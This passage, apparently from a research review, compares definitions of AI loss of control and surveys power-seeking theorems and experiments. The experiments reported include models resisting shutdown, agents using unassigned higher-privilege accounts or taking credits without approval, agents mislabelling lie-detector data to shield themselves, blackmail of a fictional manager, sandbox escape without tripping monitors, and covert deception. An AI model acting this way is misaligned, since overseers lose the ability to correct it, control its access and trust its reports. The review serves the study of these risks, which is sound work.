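They report that all seven indicators have appeared in real use as well as in experiments, which puts the world at Level 2 or higher on their scale, but acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential to cause loss of control. Both can be true because the indicators are only loosely connected to loss of control. For example, the CoinRun agent displayed goal misgeneralisation, but its developers could have closed the game at any time. The list of indicators also reintroduces a training fault and several behaviours, so anyone who uses it still has to decide what counts as deception or an unintended goal.

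### How the main definitions differ

Bengio and colleagues set the highest threshold for loss of control. They define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It requires opportunity as well as capability and propensity. Opportunity has three parts: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. An assistant with access to a shop's bank account has more opportunity than one that only answers questions, and one that runs an electricity grid has far more than either.

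Under this definition, misalignment makes loss of control more likely but isn't necessary for it, since a person could direct the system to undermine control. However, the chapter's definition of misalignment can include conflict with society's intentions, so a system ordered to escape human control would usually be misaligned too.

The EU Code's Appendix 1.4 refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment as one possible source of this risk, along with self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems, but requires none of them. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, however harmful or permanent the loss is. Read literally, the definition might cover the OpenAI model in Vaid's experiments, which usually ignored its instructions once it had seen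 a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. Nobody could reliably direct the model then, though anyone running the experiment could have shut it down. Regulators are unlikely to read the definition this literally, because the Code is about risks with a significant impact on the EU market.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system diverges so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The system must overstep its limits, but it doesn't have to be misaligned. Their definition takes the operator's point of view, which matters if criminals steal a model and use it for attacks. The original operator can't stop the model, but the criminals can, so it doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a system be outside "anyone's" control.

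Chinese documents increasingly address loss of control. The 2024 framework from the standards committee TC260 describes an active takeover by an AI and leaves out the setting in which people use it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the committee's 2025 work. Version 3.0 of the framework was published on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), it separates risks within the technology from those in its application and those that follow from its use, and adds a framework for managing AI agents. The same month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

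*AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a large state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considers it unlikely in the near term. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, official guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced AI only briefly.

The World Internet Conference report, whose writing group is mostly from Beijing institutions, puts loss of control over highly autonomous systems under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks". The same category includes deception and self-replication, which the EU Code lists as possible sources of lost control. Someone using the report's category to classify a model's behaviour could therefore record deception without deciding whether it might lead to loss of control.

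| Definition | What people lose | Is misalignment required? | Are capability and deployment conditions? | Does a gradual handover of decisions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | No, but it raises the risk | Yes, both | No |
| EU Code | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No, it is one possible source | No, though the Code lists both as sources of risk | Only if people lose one of the three abilities |
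| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator's ability to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | No, but the system must exceed its authorised limits | Neither is named | Not under the definition, though their discussion includes it |
| TC260 (2024) | Control that an AI tries to seize | Not named | It describes capable systems but no deployment condition | Not mentioned |
| World Internet Conference | Effective human control | Not named | High autonomy | It fits better under the report's structural risks |

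### When people hand over decisions gradually

Suppose the shop's owner lets the assistant take over ordering, then pricing, then dealing with suppliers. After five years, nobody on the staff knows how to do these jobs. The assistant has never disobeyed and the off switch works, but the shop would have to close if anyone used it.

Researchers often call this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight. Bengio and colleagues set the passive kind aside in a footnote and discuss similar scenarios in a separate chapter on human autonomy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts their definition word for word but counts overdependence on AI as a form of "accidental" loss of control. The definition can support both readings, because regaining control from a system that everyone depends on could well be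 extremely costly.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the Soviet Union to illustrate the difference. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, which was a loss of control *to* the political system. The system then came to exist mainly to preserve itself, in ways no participant fully controlled, which was a loss of control *of* it. They think loss of control of AI is also most likely to emerge gradually. This fits awkwardly with their definition, because an assistant that accepts every new responsibility its owner offers never exceeds its authorised limits.

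Gruetzemacher separates adversarial from accidental cases because they need different responses. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, so governments would need a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, from isolating the system to cutting power to critical infrastructure. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. These make sense for AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise, since disconnecting them ends the problem. They would do little for the dependent shop, which is harmed by losing the connection. Its owner needs trained staff and a way to order stock by hand.

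The distinction also limits the argument that control can be judged without knowing a system's goals. The owner can establish that the assistant won't stop even if the owner doesn't know why. But to choose what to do next, the owner must at least guess whether the assistant will resist being stopped.

Some definitions of loss of control require misalignment. Gruetzemacher cites a framework by Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with three components: misalignment, corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment. An obedient assistant that has made itself indispensable would presumably not qualify. It seems better to give gradual dependence its own entry in a taxonomy, because testing whether a system can be switched off would never reveal it.

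### What California requires companies to report

Stix and colleagues list California's SB 53 among recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control. As signed in September 2025, the law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the most advanced models must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Incident | Must harm have occurred? | Other conditions |
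|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without authorisation | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

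The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm on this scale only when it arises in certain ways, including when a model evades the control of its developer or user. The usual 15-day reporting deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and its injury condition excludes some clear cases of it. Suppose a model openly ignores every shutdown command for a week, without hiding anything or hurting anyone, until engineers cut its power. This incident fits none of the four descriptions. If the model had instead shut down on request after falsifying a monitoring log, the developer might have had to report it. The law therefore covers deception at an earlier stage than loss of control. That may be reasonable, since a developer can see open defiance but could easily miss a lie, but the state would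 also want to know about the defiance.

The EU Code also doesn't treat loss of control as a reportable event in itself. Its reporting deadlines depend on the result: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The Code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses don't start any of these deadlines, but companies may include them when they report patterns. The model that ignored its shutdown commands might appear in a report only as part of such a pattern.

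A bill in the US Senate takes the opposite approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise these as including an AI behaving contrary to human instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or pursuing goals its designers didn't intend. This would cover the defiant model, but also a coding assistant that edits the wrong file. If companies had to report every case like that, the serious ones would be hard to find.

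Stix and colleagues offer an option between these extremes by grading events on severity and persistence. A "deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can end it. "Strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Apollo Research, which published the work, says the team also examined how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity define loss of control. A law based on these grades could require urgent reports of bounded cases and periodic counts of deviations, even if nobody had been injured. It would still need to specify how severe an event must be to count as more than a deviation. The defiant model's behaviour did no damage, so it might be classed as a deviation unless severity included the harm an event could have caused.

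### What "control" means

Legislators leave the central term undefined, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most accounts never explain what control is either, so it is unclear what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to succeed, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, control means getting what one wants rather than having power over a machine. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

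They think control in this sense has four requirements, which are easy to see in the shop:

- The owner must be able to set goals and change them, for instance by deciding to stop selling televisions.
- There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The owner needs to know what is in stock, choose what to order and be able to place the order.
- The owner must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. One person can't check an assistant that places 5,000 orders an hour.
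- The goals of the shop's parts must fit together well enough. An assistant that maximises sales could undermine a plan to build up loyal customers.

Misalignment is a failure of the last requirement, so Chin and colleagues agree that it is only one route to lost control. They also argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining any. For example, the assistant might fill the stock records with errors, so that the owner no longer knows what to order and the shop fails. The assistant hasn't escaped or seized anything, and the owner could have switched it off at any time. Such scenarios don't require superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues say they have long been possible.

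Their definition is too broad for an entry in an AI risk taxonomy. A flood in the stockroom could also leave the owner unable to achieve the shop's goals. Even if the entry covered only losses caused by AI, it would include everything from a spreadsheet error to the end of human government. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by saying that control exists at different levels and is always relative to somebody. An owner can lose control of the stock records but keep control of the business, and the customers may not share the owner's loss. A taxonomy could use these distinctions if each entry specified whose control it concerns and at what level.

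Chin and colleagues' criticism also weakens some definitions less than others. The EU Code's three abilities amount to a practical definition of control over a model, and a company can test each of them. But the Code doesn't explain how losing control of a model would harm other things people care about. If a music app kept recommending the same song and nobody could stop it, people would have lost control of the app and very little else. Chin and colleagues are right that writers often assume loss of control would lead to other harms without showing how.

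They also mention Lee's objection that people never had control of AI and so can't lose it. People may never have been able to predict exactly what a model will do, but developers can shut down the models on their own servers, so they do have some control to lose.

### How strong the evidence is

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority. The most systematic attempt at such an assessment so far is the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues. They define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, but they examine only cases in which a system seeks power without anyone intending it to. They exclude passive loss of control and systems that are merely unpredictable.

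Since nobody has observed the outcome, they examined eight properties that could contribute to it. They chose 19 studies and judged the evidence in each by three standards:

- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure, for example deception rather than memorised text.
- **Content validity:** whether it covers the whole property or only part of it.
- **External validity:** whether the result is likely to hold outside the experiment.

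Three of the researchers scored each study on each standard as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled differences by majority vote. One "insufficient" score made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the study made the property plausible or implausible, depending on its result: "weakly" if most scores were doubtful and "highly" if most were reasonable. They then combined the studies of each property.

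| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

The evidence for loss of control is summarised as "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of the outcome. The grade also doesn't combine the eight properties, because no tested model shows how they would work together. A system might have all eight and remain under control because nobody had given it the necessary access.

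The scoring gives a study with a striking result and one serious flaw the same "speculative" label as a study that found nothing. The three researchers' scores also weren't fully independent, because they all saw comments from AI models on possible flaws in each study, although the models assigned no scores. The sample probably favours dramatic findings, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which makes it more notable that no property was rated "highly plausible".

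The review's verdict on situational awareness is its least secure. It becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. It also seems at odds with the statement by Bengio and colleagues, eight months earlier, that models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Part of the explanation is that many tests can't distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts. Another part is that the researchers stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and assessed models from mid-2025 or earlier.

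Agents have improved a good deal since then. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents couldn't yet work independently for long enough to make loss of control possible. By November, the World Internet Conference was charting the length of tasks that agents complete half the time, and it included METR's caution that estimates above 16 hours are highly uncertain. The ability to work for longer removes one reason to think that a system couldn't resist its operators, though it doesn't show that the system would.

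Better experiments may not settle the question. None of the 19 studies scored well on external validity, and Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a model can copy itself beyond its developer's reach would give it a real opportunity to do so, and if the model succeeded, the test could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

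## Power-seeking as a behaviour, a goal and a prediction

Many people who worry about losing control of AI expect capable systems to seek power, that is, to acquire or keep resources, access or influence beyond what their tasks require. Taxonomies use the term "power-seeking" for a behaviour, a propensity or a prediction.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways an AI agent can resist its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, from arguing openly to cancelling the shutdown. The classification is based on the agent's behaviour, whatever its reason. The EU Code lists power-seeking as a propensity. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed governance framework, presents it as a prediction about agents with almost any goal. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats.

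A shop assistant who secretly copies the stockroom key has shown power-seeking behaviour, and one who does so in every job has a propensity for it. The prediction is that almost anyone who works in a shop will want the key.

### Why power is useful for many goals

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the basic argument with a chess robot, which can't play good chess if someone turns it off and so should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an earlier post on Omohundro's site, adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Nobody has to give the robot a goal of surviving or getting rich, because both help it play chess.

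*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that the same few means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system won't necessarily care about anything that would restrain it.

It takes several more steps to get from there to a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

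1. It will become possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

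Instrumental convergence is the main support for premise 4, because a system with almost any unwanted goal would find power useful. It also supports premise 3, because developers would struggle to find a useful goal that power wouldn't help a system achieve. Premise 2 is hard to dispute now that companies compete to sell ever more capable agents.

### The theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. In its model, a state is a situation the agent can be in, such as "switched off" or "in the warehouse". The agent's actions move it between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An option is a possible future, described by how often the agent would visit each state if it followed a particular policy.

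They define the power of a state as how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

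Suppose a robot must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one end state, "off". The right branch leads to a corridor, where the robot can choose between three end states: the warehouse, the office and the shop floor. The robot stays for ever in the end state it reaches. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| End states | Off | Warehouse, office, shop floor |
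| Power after taking the branch | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward functions that favour the branch | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A robot that is off gets the random reward assigned to "off", which averages 1/2. A robot in the corridor can choose the highest of three such rewards, which averages 3/4. The bottom row is for a robot that maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future. That robot goes to the end state with the highest reward, which is "off" only a quarter of the time.

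The conclusion doesn't depend on random rewards. Suppose "off" is worth 4, the warehouse 3, the office 2 and the shop floor 1, so the robot's best option is to be off. Those four values can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 4 in six of them, and the robot goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward. For any reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour avoiding a given end state as favour staying in it, provided that the agent can reach another. Since models often represent shutdown as an end state, this is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

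### Whether useful power leads to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's argument needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence usually provides. Power could help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit". Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

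The theorem also concerns shutdown, which an agent can avoid without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that ideal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power covers any improvement in an agent's ability to reach its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose the robot's left branch led to 100 such states, and it counted a different flock of sheep in each. The left branch would then have 100 of the 103 end states, so about 97% of reward functions would favour it. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could make AI safe by adding harmless states like these. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, counting end states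 is not a good guide to what it would do.

Reshuffling rewards also reveals little about which values an agent is likely to have. Someone who could help an old lady across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling the value of those four outcomes make a crime the best option, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one.

The best reply is Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which addresses an earlier version of the critique in Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney defines one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent produce every set of outcome probabilities available in the other position, and others too. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's abilities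 in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

On this account, survival is useful because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, but it can also do other things. The Dreamland example doesn't defeat this argument, since a robot that stays on can count sheep too. But the argument leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. A robot that refuses and then does nothing has still refused, which might matter to an agent that cares about people's wishes.

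Tarsney also proves that some pairs of choices can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it promotes one |
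|---|---|---|
| Happy with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Predicting the agent's choice here requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict little in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and takes resources. It would predict more if an agent had a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

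Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also considers agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow found biases towards certain choices, such as those that leave more choices open later, but no guarantees. Instead of averaging over goals, *The Veto Variable* argues that shutting an agent down before it has finished sets back any goal that takes time to achieve. That is true, but the agent may have other goals that matter more to it.

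Thorstad seems right that none of these results establishes catastrophic goal pursuit. Tarsney doesn't claim that they do, and doesn't show that real systems' goals will resemble random ones. But as Tarsney points out, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Whether the theorem describes trained systems

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers agents that follow an optimal policy in a world with a finite number of states. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give an agent only a partial view of its surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their version covers many kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

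Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Learned policies don't always do so. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run right.

A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, the agent could then rank the available states in any order. If shutdown is one of many such states, the agent will probably prefer another.

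Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't think it's acceptable to steal an albino snake. Language models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, so the possible goals aren't equally likely. CoinRun supports this to some extent. Training didn't determine which goal the agent would learn, but the agent learned one closely connected with where the coin had been, rather than a random preference among the game's states.

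So the assumption of equal likelihood looks false for current systems. As Turner and colleagues point out, developers also choose rewards for a reason, which makes some reward functions far more likely than others. The theorems explain why power-seeking could arise without anyone intending it, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

### Experiments on resisting shutdown

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

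These models had a task to finish and no instruction to let the shutdown happen, so they may simply have been trying to follow instructions. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

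Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested whether unclear instructions had caused the resistance. When they told three leading models to comply by continuing to request the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. If self-preservation had caused the resistance, it should have persisted after that explanation.

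But confusion about which instruction took priority may not fully explain why models resisted shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues also moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's instructions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this made most models more likely to resist. If confusion were the only cause, the move should have reduced resistance.

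Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test, with 15 models, 142 scenarios and 6,944 conversations. In each scenario, a simulated person asked an agent with tools to make a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. The agent resisted the change in 26.4% of conversations, and in 70% of those the person did not get the outcome they needed. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

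Agents resisted most often, in 69% of conversations, when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power. Resisting that loss is closer to most people's idea of power-seeking than resisting shutdown, which agents did at a rate near the middle of the range.

The agents' reasons varied. They mentioned their own fate in 37% of the cases of resistance, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be misleading, so Zhang and colleagues also compared closely matched scenarios:

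- A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of conversations. The figure was 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.
- When a cost cut would remove the agent, agents resisted in 51% of conversations. They resisted in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool instead.
- Agents labelling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of conversations when the detector would monitor the agent itself. This fell to 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

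The lie-detector result suggests that some agents protect themselves, but in the clinic and tool results, agents seem to act more out of concern for the work or the people who depend on it.

The 26.4% figure also needs careful interpretation because the person usually left the decision to the agent, so an agent that kept running might have used poor judgement without disobeying anyone. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which seems a poor example of power-seeking. The researchers count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

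In a well-known experiment, models blackmailed a fictional manager. Uuk and colleagues point out that a model could preserve its goal only by causing harm, so the scenario may have tested problem-solving rather than self-preservation.

### Experiments on taking access and resources

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to submit a job before a deadline and could do so through a higher-privilege account that nobody had assigned to it. In another, an agent facing a budget shortfall could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other tasks let the agent tamper with shutdown controls.

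The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers also changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version. The rates below are calculated from the differences they report.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
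| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The fall from 8.1% to 0.5% is good evidence that the models took the shortcut because it helped, since the rules allowed it in both cases. This supports the modest claim that agents acquire access and resources when these are useful. It doesn't show that agents with many different final goals would do the same, because the researchers assigned every task.

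Confusion about the rules is a less convincing explanation here than in the maths experiment. In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the agent's actions suggested that it took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83 cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant limits. However, it may not have understood the document, and vague rules did raise the rate.

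Some agents may have lacked an acceptable way to fail. In a follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to four of 18. On a blocked budget task in the main experiment, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

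### Whether taking extra permissions counts

Suppose the electronics shop's AI assistant has to place a £2,000 stock order by midnight, but its own login has a £500 spending limit. It finds the manager's login and uses it to place the order. Whether this is power-seeking depends first on whether "what the task calls for" includes staying within the spending limit.

The task should include the limit, because the owner asked for that too. If the task were only to get the stock ordered, the manager's login would be necessary, and an agent could excuse almost any seizure of access in the same way. With the limit included, using the manager's login is power-seeking as a behaviour, even if the assistant's only goal is to complete the order. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a compatible definition in its instructions to an AI judge, which cover unintended intermediate goals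 that nobody explicitly requested but that serve an assigned goal.

Using the login would not be power-seeking if the manager had told the assistant to do it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' total of 86 cases is therefore slightly too high for this purpose, because 18 of them come from the two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. They apply their label to a type of action and don't claim that every case was a violation.

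One order is little evidence of the assistant's propensities. The owner would need to see whether it exceeds its limits on other tasks, especially when the official procedure works. It would also help to know what the assistant does after midnight. If it stops using the manager's login once it has placed the order, it has taken only as much power as the order required. Saving the password for later, or giving its own account a higher limit, would give the owner more reason to suspect a general tendency to gain power.

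Evidence from one system with one kind of job wouldn't confirm the prediction that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power. The useful facts for an incident record are what access the agent took, whether anyone had allowed it, and whether the agent kept it after finishing the task.

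## What tests show about deception, manipulation and situational awareness

Classifying capabilities and propensities separately is useful only if testers can measure one without the other. They can do this fairly well for deception and manipulation, but it becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

### Asking for the behaviour or waiting for it

A capability test measures how well a model does something when instructed to. A propensity test measures how often the model does it when it has an opportunity and a reason but no instruction. The role-play in which the shop's AI assistant had to lie to a tester about customers' legal protection was a capability test. To test the assistant's propensity to lie, the owner could send in a hesitant customer and let the assistant see that sales are below target, without mentioning lying.

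Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but not quite as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. The result doesn't show how readily the released model would help with such a campaign or start one itself.

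Testers can also remove refusals from the results afterwards. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In one experiment, the researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach and do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. Its success rate over all runs was therefore

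$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

The 45% is much closer to a measure of ability. No model tested earlier had reached 15% of attempts, so comparing that with the 16% would hide a large increase in ability. The 45% still depends partly on propensity, because how often the model refused may have depended on how hard the task was.

A capability test can also reveal a propensity by accident. In an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Nobody had told it to involve outsiders. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release, so the 21% is not an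 estimate for ordinary use, but it is still evidence of a tendency.

### Deception

To show that a model has deceived someone, a tester has to rule out an honest mistake. The survey *AI Deception* calls a message deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The person who receives it forms a belief that differs from the sender's own.
- That person then acts reasonably, given the belief.
- The action benefits the sender, or could.

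The definition is meant to avoid claims about intention. It excludes hallucination, in which a model makes things up without gaining anything from the listener's response. But to apply the first condition, a tester still has to find out what the model "believes".

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from mistakes. The researchers ask a model a factual question in neutral terms, then pressure it to give a different answer, for example by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide. They count it as a lie if the model contradicts its neutral answer, and as a mistake if it is wrong both times. Of the 30 models they tested, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Larger models were more accurate on factual questions but no more honest.

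These rates are hard to classify as propensities, because the pressure sometimes comes close to an instruction. A model that plays a press officer may lie because it thinks the role calls for it. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* counts a model as deceptively aligned only if it strategically deceives people in pursuit of goals its designers didn't intend. A model that lies to its users on secret instructions from its designers doesn't qualify, because it is doing what the designers wanted. MASK therefore shows that models will readily lie under pressure, but not that they lie to pursue goals of their own.

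Apollo and OpenAI came closer to measuring an unprompted tendency in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After the researchers trained both models to reason about written principles against covert action, the rates fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini.

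The training was meant to change what the models tend to do, and nothing suggests that it made them less able to deceive. A company that recorded only capabilities would therefore have little reason to record an improvement. The remaining covert actions could still matter a great deal in a model that handles millions of tasks. The researchers also doubted how far they could trust the fall in covert actions, because of the models' awareness of being tested.

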